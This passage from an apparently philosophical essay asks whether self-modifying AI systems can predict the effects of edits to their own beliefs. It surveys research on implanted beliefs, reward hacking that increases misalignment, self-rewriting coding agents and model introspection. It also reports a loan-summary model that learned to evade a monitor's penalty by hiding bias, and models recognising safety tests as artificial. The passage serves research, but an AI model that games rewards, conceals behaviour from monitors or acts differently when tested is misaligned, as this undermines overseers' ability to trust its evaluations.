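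Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, asked whether a model would be protected in the same way if it already believed the hacks were acceptable. They trained Llama 3.3 on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. By the usual tests, the model acquired the belief, since it spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debate and approved of its own hacks.

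Then they let it learn to hack on 103 programming problems, and it became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. On a measure that averaged ten kinds of misconduct, training runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. An interpreter who had questioned the model beforehand would have concluded that it held the belief and predicted the opposite result.

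Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents made the model connect reward hacking with misconduct more strongly, and that this outweighed the favorable message. In another experiment, they used documents to connect reward hacking with particular ethical opinions, a connection the model had no reason to make before. As they intended, the models that learned to hack also adopted those opinions. It may therefore be easier to foresee the effects of giving a model a new association than of overriding one it already has.

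Their results also mean that two models can respond differently to the same edit because of what they learned earlier. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that two models given identical fine-tuning can end up with different values if they were first trained on different descriptions of how a model should behave. An engineer who knows only about the latest edit may therefore lack the information she needs to predict its effect.

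Even the prompt meant to prevent misalignment may not work reliably. It worked for Jose and Stastny, but they report that Golechha and others found no measurable benefit when trying to replicate the result on other models.

### Forecasts from the training data

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the effects of training can be predicted before it takes place. The study covered 17 models, 32 sets of training data and 16 kinds of failure, such as sycophancy and deception. For each combination, a forecaster estimated the chance that the training would noticeably increase that failure, beyond the drift that harmless training causes. The researchers measured the actual change by comparing how often the model chose the bad answer to 200 multiple-choice questions before and after training.

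The main score, called AUROC, is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case in which the failure increased than to one in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when simply asked for a forecast. Models asked to forecast the effects of their own upcoming training scored 0.448. In these tests, models showed no special insight into what training would do to them, but they were also weaker than the other forecasters, which may explain the difference.

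A more structured method did much better, scoring 0.801. One language model examined the training data and wrote a report on its flaws, and another rated how strongly the data pushed toward each kind of failure. A simple statistical formula combined these ratings with how common the failure was in earlier experiments and how often the model being trained already showed it. On test cases balanced so that the failure increased in exactly half of them, the method's yes-or-no predictions were right 69.7 percent of the time.

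Most of the forecaster's success came from the rating of how strongly the data pushed toward misbehavior of any kind. This fits the idea that bad advice strengthens a general character. The forecaster read the data and judged what conduct they would encourage, as a parent might judge the likely effect of a child's friends, without needing to know anything about the model's weights.

Measurements from inside the model may also help. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict its detailed alignment scores afterward. Persona vectors are another way to screen training data for a trait, but *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* suggests this screening will be unreliable when the data differ much from the examples used to produce the vector.

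A 70 percent success rate is well above chance but too low for high-stakes use. Chen and colleagues also worked only with small sets of 1,000 examples and one kind of training. When they used their forecasts to remove suspicious examples from real training data, the models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

### Trying a hundred and fifty edits

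Engineers who can't foresee which edit will work can try many of them on copies of the model. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set up AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to do this for ten common faults in small language models. The agents proposed a training method, spent about half an hour using it to train a copy of the model, checked the copy's score and tried again. They worked in teams of five for up to 48 hours.

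The researchers measured success by how much of the distance to a perfect score a method covered:

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

They combined the results of several tests for each fault by taking a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve the result of one test scored zero overall. They also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

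| Fault | Methods tried | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | 163 | 82% |
| Following instructions hidden in data | 151 | 79% |
| Giving in to attempts to bypass its safeguards | 152 | 67% |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% |
| Violating privacy | 209 | 57% |
| Seeking power | 162 | 41% |
| Making claims a source does not support | 200 | 40% |
| Hiding uncertainty | 188 | 39% |
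| Sycophancy | 221 | 26% |

The best of 150 noisy scores is partly due to luck, so Chen and colleagues checked the ten winning methods on a test the agents had never seen. All ten still beat the original model.

They also asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults. Each had up to eight hours but couldn't test an idea and revise it. For three of the faults, no one proposed a method that improved the scores and left the model's general abilities intact. The agents' best methods did better on all seven, though the comparison is uneven because the agents could learn from their mistakes. These experienced researchers often could not predict which edit would work, but testing one edit after another could find one.

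A hyperplastic agent that could copy itself could do the same, and it would also have to check for unintended damage. When Claude Sonnet 5 used this approach to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, the researchers rejected any solution that fixed some faults but made another significantly worse. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best remaining solution had closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released.

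Such tests can only find the problems they were designed to detect. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of later training that exposed the hidden effect of Jose and Stastny's documents.

### Are these really beliefs?

A critic could say that these experiments measure what models output, and that output is not belief. An actor playing a baker can insist that cakes bake at 450 degrees and still set his own oven to 350. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that an implanted belief is open to the same doubts about role-playing and context as any other belief we might ascribe to a model. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies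 rather than crisp beliefs that are easy to check. A model's words also may not match its choices. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), steering sometimes had different effects on how forgiving a model sounded and how forgivingly it played.

Slocum and colleagues, however, looked beyond the outputs. They trained probes, simple classifiers, to tell from a model's activations whether it was processing a true or a false statement. Except for the most absurd claims, the probes mostly classed the implanted falsehoods as true and the facts they had replaced as false. Stricter probes, trained specifically to catch implanted falsehoods, caught most of them but missed all the claims about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The model may still believe an implanted claim that a probe picks out. The synthetic documents use more words for surprise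 than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may be detecting traces of that wording.

Sutradhar and Roger used a different tool, which translates activations from the middle of the network into the words they point toward. They put a false fact in the original model's prompt and had it process answers that accepted the fact, written by a model trained to accept such facts. The tool often produced words such as "false" and "wrong". In the trained model itself, it produced these words about as rarely as it did for true facts. But Sutradhar and Roger warn against trusting their own behavioral tests too far, because they also trained a version of the model not to mention where it got the facts, and a model rewarded for appearing to believe something may learn only to appear to believe it.

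The objection also assumes that a belief is hidden behind a system's behavior. Dennett instead judges an ascription of belief by how widely and reliably it predicts behavior, so writing code for an oven and estimating a bakery's budget are good tests of what a model believes about cakes. The model that used the inverse cube law but rejected it when asked to find mistakes did not fully believe it, and Dennett's view allows for partial belief. On the same view, Jose and Stastny's result shows that the usual tests cover too narrow a range of situations.

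If the critic is nonetheless right that language models have no beliefs, the experiments do not show that anyone can foresee the effects of editing a belief. But Roden concluded that talk of beliefs would be useless, whether or not it was true. Someone who supposes that the edited model believes cakes bake at 450 degrees can predict the code it will write for an oven, so the supposition is useful even if it is not literally true.

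### From one model to the next

A regularity found in one model is of little use for editing another unless it holds there too, and several have held across models. Sutradhar and Roger found similar trends in three models from different developers, and Slocum and colleagues found that their method worked better in larger models. Chen and colleagues' winning training methods still helped in models up to 4.7 times as large as those the agents worked on. The structured forecaster in *Alignment Forecasting* learned from 12 weaker models and was tested only on five stronger ones.

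Exact measurements carry over less well. Nghiem and colleagues think their warning signal may need recalibration before anyone can rely on it in a new setting. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes traits for which the standard method found no usable vector in one model, but a vector from a closely related model worked. The paper leaves open whether its overall pattern of which traits respond to steering would hold in other models or after fine-tuning.

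An engineer can therefore predict fairly well what will happen if she gives a model a plausible new belief, connects two ideas it had not connected before, or strengthens a trait for which she has a tested vector. She is much more likely to be wrong if the edit contradicts something the model has learned thoroughly, or if she needs to predict every side effect.

Her predictions also mix two vocabularies. The toxic persona is a direction in a model's activations that a machine can measure without using the concept of malice. But researchers discovered that the direction mattered by observing malicious answers, and they use it to predict more of them. Engineers who edit language models keep switching between the two vocabularies and recheck the connection when the model changes, whereas Roden expected hyperplastic agents to need an entirely different vocabulary.

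All of these experiments changed the weights or activations of networks that had learned from large amounts of human writing. None involved replacing a model's basic design with a new kind and then trying to predict what the model would believe. Roden's argument is hardest to answer in that case, and these results are of little help to an engineer facing it.

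## How close do present AI systems come to rewriting themselves?

In the experiments on language models, engineers did the editing, and the models had no say in it. Other researchers have built systems that edit themselves. To judge how close these come to a hyperplastic agent, we can split Roden's definition into four conditions. The agent must be able to:

1. change every part of itself, both its physical makeup and the way it functions;
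2. make those changes as fine as it likes;
3. remain an agent afterward;
4. remain able to make further changes of the same kind.

Roden denied that an agent meeting the four conditions could foresee how a change would affect its own mind. The conditions do not require such foresight, but a system that met all four and had it would be a counterexample to his claim, so it matters how much foresight present systems have.

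According to *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a program that writes code changes itself only if the change lasts and affects how it handles later tasks. By that standard, a model that repairs a railway's booking site has not changed itself, because the repair affects only the site.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that supplies the model's instructions, tools and memory. Since the program is text, the agent can edit it like any other code.

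The Darwin Gödel Machine works this way. Its name refers to an older theoretical design, the Gödel machine, which would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, considered such proofs impossible in practice and tested each change instead. They began with one simple agent, which used the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to edit its code, and repeated four steps:

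1. The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favoring those that score well and have few descendants.
2. That agent examines records of its own attempts at programming problems and proposes an improvement.
3. It makes the improvement in its own code, which produces a new version.
4. The system tests the new version and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the problems on a test called SWE-bench, compared with 20 percent for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agent had given itself a tool for replacing part of a file instead of the whole file, and had begun trying each problem several times and choosing the best attempt. But it could not change the language model, which does most of what we would call thinking, or the procedure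 for choosing and testing new versions.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended what the system could edit. The earlier system decided what to improve by following a fixed procedure that people had written and that suited only programming. In the new system, a single program contains both the code that performs a task and the code that makes improvements, and the agent may rewrite all of it. Its initial instruction is simply to modify any part of that program.

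The researchers tested the système on predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and on designing rewards for training a simulated robot. Accuracy on the papers rose from 0 to 0.71, though the initial score was 0 only because the agent had given its answers in the wrong format. The robot score rose from 0.06 to 0.37. A version that could not improve its own way of making improvements reached 0 on the papers and 0.21 on the robot task. When the researchers applied the improved editing procedure to a new task, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems, it raised accuracy by 0.62 within 50 rounds, while the original procedure produced no improvement.

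Even here, the language model, the tests and the number of rounds stayed fixed, and in the main experiments so did the method of choosing which agents to develop. Zhang and colleagues did this partly for safety and partly to prevent agents from raising their scores by changing how they were scored. They point out that any real system has some fixed boundary, even if it is only the hardware.

Other recent systems have similar limits. The agent in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) has instructions to make one focused change at a time and not to edit its tests or the code that runs the improvement process. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that even systems that modify their own implementation may rely on a fixed procedure for generating and judging modifications.

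Most of these systems edit themselves between tasks, but *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two that change while they run. Gödel Agent replaces parts of its program in working memory, and Live-SWE-Agent builds itself new tools in the middle of a job. Ana editing her worries away before a meeting would be more like these two.

### A model that writes its own lessons

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) describe SEAL, a method that changes a model's weights. They gave a model a passage and asked it to list what followed from the passage. They then fine-tuned the model on its own list and asked it questions about the passage, which it could no longer see.

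Before any training, the model answered 32.7 percent of the questions correctly, and fine-tuning on the passage alone raised the score to 33.5 percent. Fine-tuning on the model's own list raised it to 39.7 percent. The researchers then had the model write several lists for each passage, tried each one, and trained the model to write more lists like the ones that worked best. After two rounds, it answered 47 percent correctly. Fine-tuning on lists written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave a score of 46.3 percent.

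These edits change the weights only indirectly. The model chooses sentences to train on, and a fixed training rule determines how each weight changes. The weights are never part of the model's input, because there are far too many to fit in the text it can process at once. Roden's agent, by contrast, directly cuts one link between milk and a memory. In a second experiment, the model also chose settings such as how long to train, but it still could not change the training rule.

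*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up to SEAL, notes that a self-edit could in principle be any code, including code that changes the program around the model. But there are so many possible edits that the paper, like SEAL, limits the model to writing training data and choosing settings.

### Surviving one's own edits

Present systems can lose the ability to edit themselves. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, an agent may damage its own code so badly that it can no longer edit anything. The system discards such agents and continues from others in its archive, so the ability is more secure in the system as a whole than in any one agent.

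Without backups, even a small risk that an edit destroys an agent's ability to edit would soon add up. If the risk were one in twenty per edit, an agent would have less than a 2 percent chance of getting through 80 edits with that ability intact.

SEAL's training rule is outside the model, so the model cannot damage it, but the model can damage its own knowledge. When Zweiger and colleagues had it learn one passage after another, its answers about the earlier passages gradually got worse, although the model did not collapse. Nobody had chosen to remove that knowledge, so Roden's worry that an edit might erase a belief the agent meant to keep is an ordinary engineering problem.

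It is also debatable whether these systems are agents in Roden's sense. We can predict a coding agent by assuming that it wants to fix a bug and believes the bug is in a certain file, which is enough for Dennett to count it as an agent. But Roden's agents keep themselves going, while these programs run inside closed environments, under time limits, on computers that people power and repair, and do not restart themselves if they stop working.

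### Can they tell what an edit will do?

The Darwin Gödel Machine was built on the assumption that nobody can be sure in advance whether a change to an AI agent will improve it. Zhang and colleagues noted that a new testing tool might seem certain to help a coding agent but could confuse it if the tool suited a different setup. Two of the changes that led to their best agent lowered the score before later changes raised it.

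Like the functionalist, they explain this by saying that the effects depend on too many details of the model and the task. If so, predictions should improve with practice, though Roden doubted that they would.

SEAL's results count against Roden here. In its second experiment, a small model was given visual puzzles from a collection called ARC and chose how to train itself on the examples that came with each puzzle. Before it had practiced, 20 percent of its choices led to a correct answer. The researchers then tried 15 choices for each practice puzzle and trained the model on those that worked. On new puzzles, 72.5 percent of its choices succeeded. The test used only eight puzzles, all of which the researchers already knew the model could solve with the right training, but the model had become much better at choosing in advance how to train itself. Its design stayed the same throughout,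 so Roden could reply that this is exactly the condition under which rough regularities hold.

A result from the Darwin Gödel Machine bears on that reply, because the researchers replaced the agent's language model after the run had ended. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 percent of the SWE-bench problems and the improved one 59.5 percent. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the figures were 23 and 33 percent. The improvements still helped after the model was replaced, though nobody could have predicted the size of the gain from the earlier results. These scores measure programming skill, so they are little evidence about whether a belief would survive the same replacement.

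The agents in *Hyperagents* also began keeping records without being told to. They wrote code to track scores from version to version and to store conclusions about what had gone wrong. One note, about judging research papers, described version 55 as accurate but "too harsh", since it accepted only a quarter of them, and version 64 as better balanced. The note recommended combining "gen55's critical reasoning with gen64's balance". Version 66 then accepted 94 percent of the papers. The next note attributed this to overcorrection and set a target of rejecting between 55 and 65 percent.

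This is an Agenda in Roden's sense, partly written in the psychological language that he expected self-editing agents to give up. The system described earlier versions of itself much as an editor might describe a reviewer, used the description to plan a change, and checked the result against a number. "Harsh" may be only shorthand for a low acceptance rate, but it helped the system specify which features of the two versions were worth combining. After version 66 failed, the system revised its plan in the same language.

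Comparing more versions of an agent should help further. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) criticizes earlier systems for basing each edit on one agent's record on a single task, usually a recent failure, and for using the archive only to rank agents. Its agents compare how different versions handled the same task before they edit themselves. A person planning to change her character has no other versions of herself to compare.

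### Building the next model

AI companies also use their models to develop later models. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports figures on this that Anthropic published in September 2026. The company rated its research and development work on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human involvement). At level 4, the AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at level 3 or above, where AI at least does large parts of the work under close direction.

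Anthropic also stated that Claude was not fully autonomous in any area it had measured. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that to reach level 5, a system would have to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use, all without a human.

Anthropic produced these ratings itself, with help from its own models. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

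METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey about the use of models was too small and too coarse to show much. In the September figures, the large rise since February deserves more trust than the exact percentage. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data.

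Even if the figures are accurate, they do not measure self-editing. When Claude writes code for training the next model, its own weights do not change. Similarly, if Ana teaches her successor the job, her colleagues can still predict which train she will catch on Wednesday, and they will have to get to know her successor separately.

The line between editing oneself and building a successor is not always clear. Each agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine produces an altered version of itself and stays in the archive unaltered, so it too has a successor rather than a new mind. This differs from Claude's work at Anthropic because the new version inherits the old one's code, apart from the edit, and because the old version chose the edit with little human direction. A model that retrained a copy of itself and then handed all its work to the copy would be harder to classify. An observer would have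 the same problem either way, because she would be dealing with a different system from the one she had come to know.

### Would the system notice an edit?

An agent that could tell when someone had altered its mind could at least warn the people relying on its old beliefs. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Claude models notice changes to their own activations. Lindsey told a model that he might inject a "thought" by altering its activations, used activation steering to add a pattern for text in capital letters, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought.

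Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, detected the injection and identified the concept about 20 percent of the time when he used the best place and strength. In the example with capital letters, the model reported something related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could have given the concept away, so it was not just inferring the concept from its own output. But Lindsey warns that the rest of a model's account of such an experience may be invented, that models still usually fail, and that nothing like this injection happens to them in ordinary use.

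If a model detects only a fifth of the thoughts injected into it, its failure to report one is weak evidence that none was injected. Even if the model never raises a false alarm and an experimenter injects a thought in half of all trials, there is still a 44 percent chance that a thought was injected when the model reports nothing. A follow-up, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), also leaves half of its trials without an injection, and it scores separately whether the model detects a thought and whether it names the right one. Without the injection-free trials, a model that always claimed to notice something would get a perfect score for detection.

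Lindsey also tested whether a model could recognize its own words. He put the word "bread" into a model's answer where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model called it an accident. When he repeated the test and also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity just before the word, the model accepted the word as its own. It seems to have checked the word against a trace of its earlier state that Lindsey had altered.

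People can also accept a choice they never made. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People missed most of the swaps. Many explained their supposed choice without hesitation, and some mentioned details, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

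The comparison doesn't show that the model knows itself better than people do, because "bread" was obviously out of place, while the two faces were often alike. The experiments also differed in that Johansson and colleagues changed only what people seemed to have chosen, whereas Lindsey changed the internal evidence that the model used to check its choice. If a self-editing agent altered a belief along with its memory of having held another, it would have nothing left to compare the new belief with. Records that it kept somewhere it did not edit might still show the change, as they would for one of Bennett's Credamites.

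Models also have some control over their own activity. Lindsey asked them to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The word left a stronger trace in their activity when he told them to think about it than when he told them not to, but in both cases the trace was stronger than usual. People have similar trouble when told not to think about something. This control is more like Ana turning her mind to the beach than like editing, because the model's weights don't change.

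### Which conditions are within reach

No present system meets all of Roden's conditions, and a different case comes closest to meeting each one. The table includes engineers with full access to a model because they already have some of the powers that the models lack.

| Condition | Agents that rewrite their code | SEAL | Engineers editing a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can change every part | No, the model and the tests are out of reach | No, only training data and settings | Yes, within the network |
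| Changes as fine as they like | Yes, within the program | No, a fixed rule adjusts the weights | Yes |
| What they edit still works afterward | Usually, but other people keep it running | Yes, though earlier knowledge fades | Usually |
| Ability to edit survives | Not always, so the system keeps backups | Yes, because the training rule is outside the model | Yes, because they are not editing themselves |
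| Can foresee the effects | Partly, from tests and records | Partly, after practice | Partly |

The first two conditions are the easiest to move closer to meeting. A company could give an agent a copy of its own weights and the programs that engineers use to edit them. An agent with these tools would gain the engineers' precision, along with their patchy knowledge of what an edit will do. Zhang and colleagues imagined agents that would rewrite their own training code and produce a new language model, but left this out because it would have required too much computing power and complicated the system.

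Present AI is much further from a system that could still edit itself no matter what it changed, because present systems keep that ability only with backups or with machinery they cannot modify. It is further still from a system that could change every physical part of itself, since no present system can alter the computer it runs on.

The parts that stay fixed also make these systems easier to predict. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine may rewrite its tools many times, but it cannot change the test that determines which versions the system favors. Someone who knows the test can expect later versions to do better on it, even without understanding their code. None of these agents has had to decide, as the mapmaker did, whether to keep its current desires.

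## Are modifiable AI systems harder to understand than humans?

When people predict what a colleague will do, they know which person they are predicting and roughly what people in her position want, and they can compare what she says one day with what she does the next. Someone who tries to understand a language model in terms of beliefs and desires may have none of these advantages, even if nobody has edited the model. But the model's developers can copy it, stop it and look inside it, which nobody can do with a human colleague.

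### Beliefs that change with the prompt

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, a paper by three Google DeepMind researchers, takes Dennett's view of belief and concludes that models' beliefs are "far more context dependent than animal or human beliefs". Ana may hide her low opinion of the railway from a visitor who works for it, but she still holds that opinion. A few sentences at the start of a conversation can apparently change what a model believes, even about itself.

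The researchers told Gemini, Google's model, that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini kept calling itself Qwen, and the researchers found this very difficult to stop without convincing evidence or a prompt designed to get around its instructions. They compared this with prompts that other researchers use to test whether models lie. In one, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini answered as if writing a thriller, describing its rigid posture and racing adrenaline. When the researchers told Gemini that it could stop role-playing and asked it about itself, it almost always went back to being Gemini.

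The researchers infer that the Qwen prompt changed Gemini's belief about what it was, while the other prompts only gave it a role to play. One objection is that Gemini has learned to obey its opening instructions and was only pretending because of them. The researchers doubt this because Gemini did not persist in the same way when they told it to "pretend" to be Qwen, or to be a much less plausible character.

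Either way, someone who has read the opening prompt can predict what Gemini will call itself, but someone who joins the conversation later may get it wrong. Ana's colleagues can see much of what she is reacting to, whereas a company's customers often can't see the instructions it gave its chatbot before the conversation began.

Conversation also provides weak evidence about what a model believes. If Ana says she will be on the 6:40 train but then buys a ticket for the 7:50, her colleagues will expect her on the later train. When a chatbot makes one claim and later contradicts it, an interpreter has no such action to help decide which claim it believes. It is easier to tell what a model believes when it also writes programs or operates other software, because an interpreter can compare its actions with its statements.

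### Which entity has the beliefs?

Suppose a railway company uses one model to answer thousands of customers at once. One customer persuades it that the 6:40 train leaves from platform 4, and another persuades it that the train leaves from platform 5. It isn't obvious what holds either belief, and *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares the candidates.

The model itself, meaning its design and weights, seems a poor candidate. It would have to believe both claims, and its weights stay the same while the conversations change. The hardware is no better, because a company may process one part of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip may handle many conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin therefore favor the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, regardless of which machines it runs on. On this view, one virtual instance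 believes in platform 4 and another in platform 5, so neither holds contradictory beliefs.

A conversation can also pass from one model to another, for instance when a company sends harder questions to a more expensive model. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we are talking to something that is tied to the conversation's memory and can continue through such a switch. He calls it a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs, to leave open whether it has a genuine mind.

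Jonathan Birch rejects all of these. He thinks that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, and that this is too little to make a lasting individual. Beckmann and Butlin reply that, besides the transcript, a model draws on numbers it computed and stored while processing each earlier token (a word or part of a word). In a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on these numbers through 64,000 connections (8 in each of 80 layers, for each of the 100 earlier tokens), and each connection carries 128 numbers.

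Birch could answer that the same model would compute the same numbers again from the transcript. If so, this helps an interpreter, because anyone with the transcript and the weights can restore the same conversational partner at any earlier point. A different model would compute different numbers from the same transcript, which is why Beckmann and Butlin doubt that one individual survives a switch between models.

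On their view, if changing the weights produces a different model, then fine-tuning a virtual instance ends one individual and starts another with the same transcript, rather than changing the first one's mind. A digital agent that kept rewriting its weights would be a series of short-lived individuals, and Roden's question about whether it could foresee its own later beliefs would become a question about whether it could foresee its successors' beliefs. Someone who finds this hard to accept could allow an individual to survive small changes to its weights, as people survive small changes to their brains.

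Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the idea that minds belong to characters, or personas. The model trained on bad car advice supports this somewhat, because its new character showed up in conversations that had nothing to do with cars. An interpreter who recognized the character could predict more of the model's behavior than an interpreter who treated each conversation as a separate mind.

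The blog post *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) calls the search for a physical location interesting but ultimately a dead end. An interpreter who only wants to make predictions can partly agree. Beckmann and Butlin report a proposal by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman to look for whatever we can predict by ascribing a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. On that approach, the right unit may be one conversation for predicting answers about platforms, and a character that appears in thousands of conversations for predicting bad advice.

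### Do models want the same things from one question to the next?

We can often work out an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. If a dog runs to the kitchen when a bag rustles, we can infer that it probably believes there is food there, because we can be fairly sure it wants food. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating account for most of what animals want, but nobody has a comparable list for language models. If we are unsure of both a model's beliefs and its desires, we can explain the same action in many ways.

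One response is to measure what models prefer. *Utility Engineering* (2025) elicited preferences from models and used them to compute a utility for each outcome. This works only if the preferences are coherent. If a model preferred trains to coaches, coaches to planes and planes to trains, no set of utilities would fit, just as no set of lengths fits three rods that break Davidson's rule. The paper also examined whether models' preferences have the expected utility property. An agent with this property values a gamble at the average of its outcomes' values, weighted by their chances, as the mapmaker did with its risky upgrades. The paper concludes that models have coherent value systems that go beyond repeating the biases in their training data.

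Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, are much less confident about measurements of this kind. They examined research that gives models questionnaires from social science to find out which culture's values they share, and tested three of its assumptions:

1. The measured values belong to the model and do not result from how researchers designed the test.
2. If a model agrees with a culture on a few issues, it will agree with it on others.
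3. Prompts can reliably make a model represent a particular culture.

They found significant limitations in these methods and called for systematic checks before anyone relies on the results.

The two studies measured different things, so both could be right. A model's answers may be coherent within one questionnaire but change when someone rewords the questions. Suppose a model prefers the train to the plane 95 times out of 100 when a question mentions cost, and 5 times out of 100 when it mentions speed. An interpreter who ignored the wording and saw an equal mix of questions would find no preference and predict the model's choices no better than chance. One who paid attention to the wording would be right 95 percent of the time. The model would be easy to predict, but it would not have the lasting preferences that let Ana's colleagues predict her on Wednesday from what she said on Tuesday.

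In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) suggests that when a model's verdict depends on the prompt, we might treat it as a case of what Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing. People can be in this state too. Someone may say that all her colleagues are equally capable and still give the important work to the same two. She and the model differ in degree, but the difference is large if *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* is right.

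*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses as its central test whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. It found that models' behavior in games was suggestive but not decisive evidence of this.

### What developers can do that colleagues can't

Ana will face next Wednesday only once. If her colleagues ask her to imagine it, she will remember the question and may act differently because of it. A developer can give a hundred copies of a model the same choice, and each copy will run without information about the others. If 90 choose the early train, the developer can expect between about 84 and 96 percent of a much larger group of copies to choose it. She can then change one detail, such as the time of the meeting, and see whether the choices change.

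Experiments like this can help show whether a model is acting on a belief or out of habit. Suppose a dog whines at the door as if it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden. It may mean to fool its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens doors. The owner can look doubtful and see whether the dog tries something else, but she can't erase its memory and repeat the test.

Researchers face the same problem with a model that learned to summarize loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality in its summaries. It learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* says it is unclear whether the model planned to conceal its bias or had just picked up a way of writing. A developer could tell copies of the model different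 things about the monitor and compare their summaries. If the summaries didn't differ, habit would be the better explanation.

Developers can also freeze a model, so that the version they examined is the one that runs later, and they can record every edit. They can compare two versions and list every weight that differs. That is far more than anyone will ever know about how Ana changed overnight, but the list does not identify which beliefs differ.

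These advantages are smaller when a model can tell that it is being tested. The DeepMind researchers asked several models whether the prompts used to test for lying looked like ones they would meet in real use. Larger and newer models mostly found them unconvincing. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who had probably written such a prompt, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher or an engineer. Rerunning an unconvincing test a thousand times gives a precise estimate of how the model behaves in such tests, but it may behave differently in real use.

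The railway's customers can start a new conversation, but they have none of the other tools. The company may replace the model overnight without telling them, and they can't compare the weights. So customers may find the model harder to understand than a stranger, even if its developers understand it better than they understand their own colleagues.

### Is anyone entitled to ascribe beliefs to these systems?

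The case for ascribing beliefs is strongest for language agents, which combine a language model with a memory and a procedure for making plans. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses a group of them that live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent records its observations in a file as ordinary sentences, and the language model uses the most relevant ones to plan the agent's day. One agent's file included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident, invited them and asked what activities they would like. Someone who ignored this goal would struggle to say what those conversations had in common, much as Dennett's Martian would miss the connection between the car and the bottle of wine.

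Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that these agents have beliefs and desires on almost every theory they consider. If AI systems have no experiences, an exception is the theory that a desire requires a disposition to feel pleasure. Schwitzgebel's theory also gives experience a role in belief, and under it such an agent might be a borderline case.

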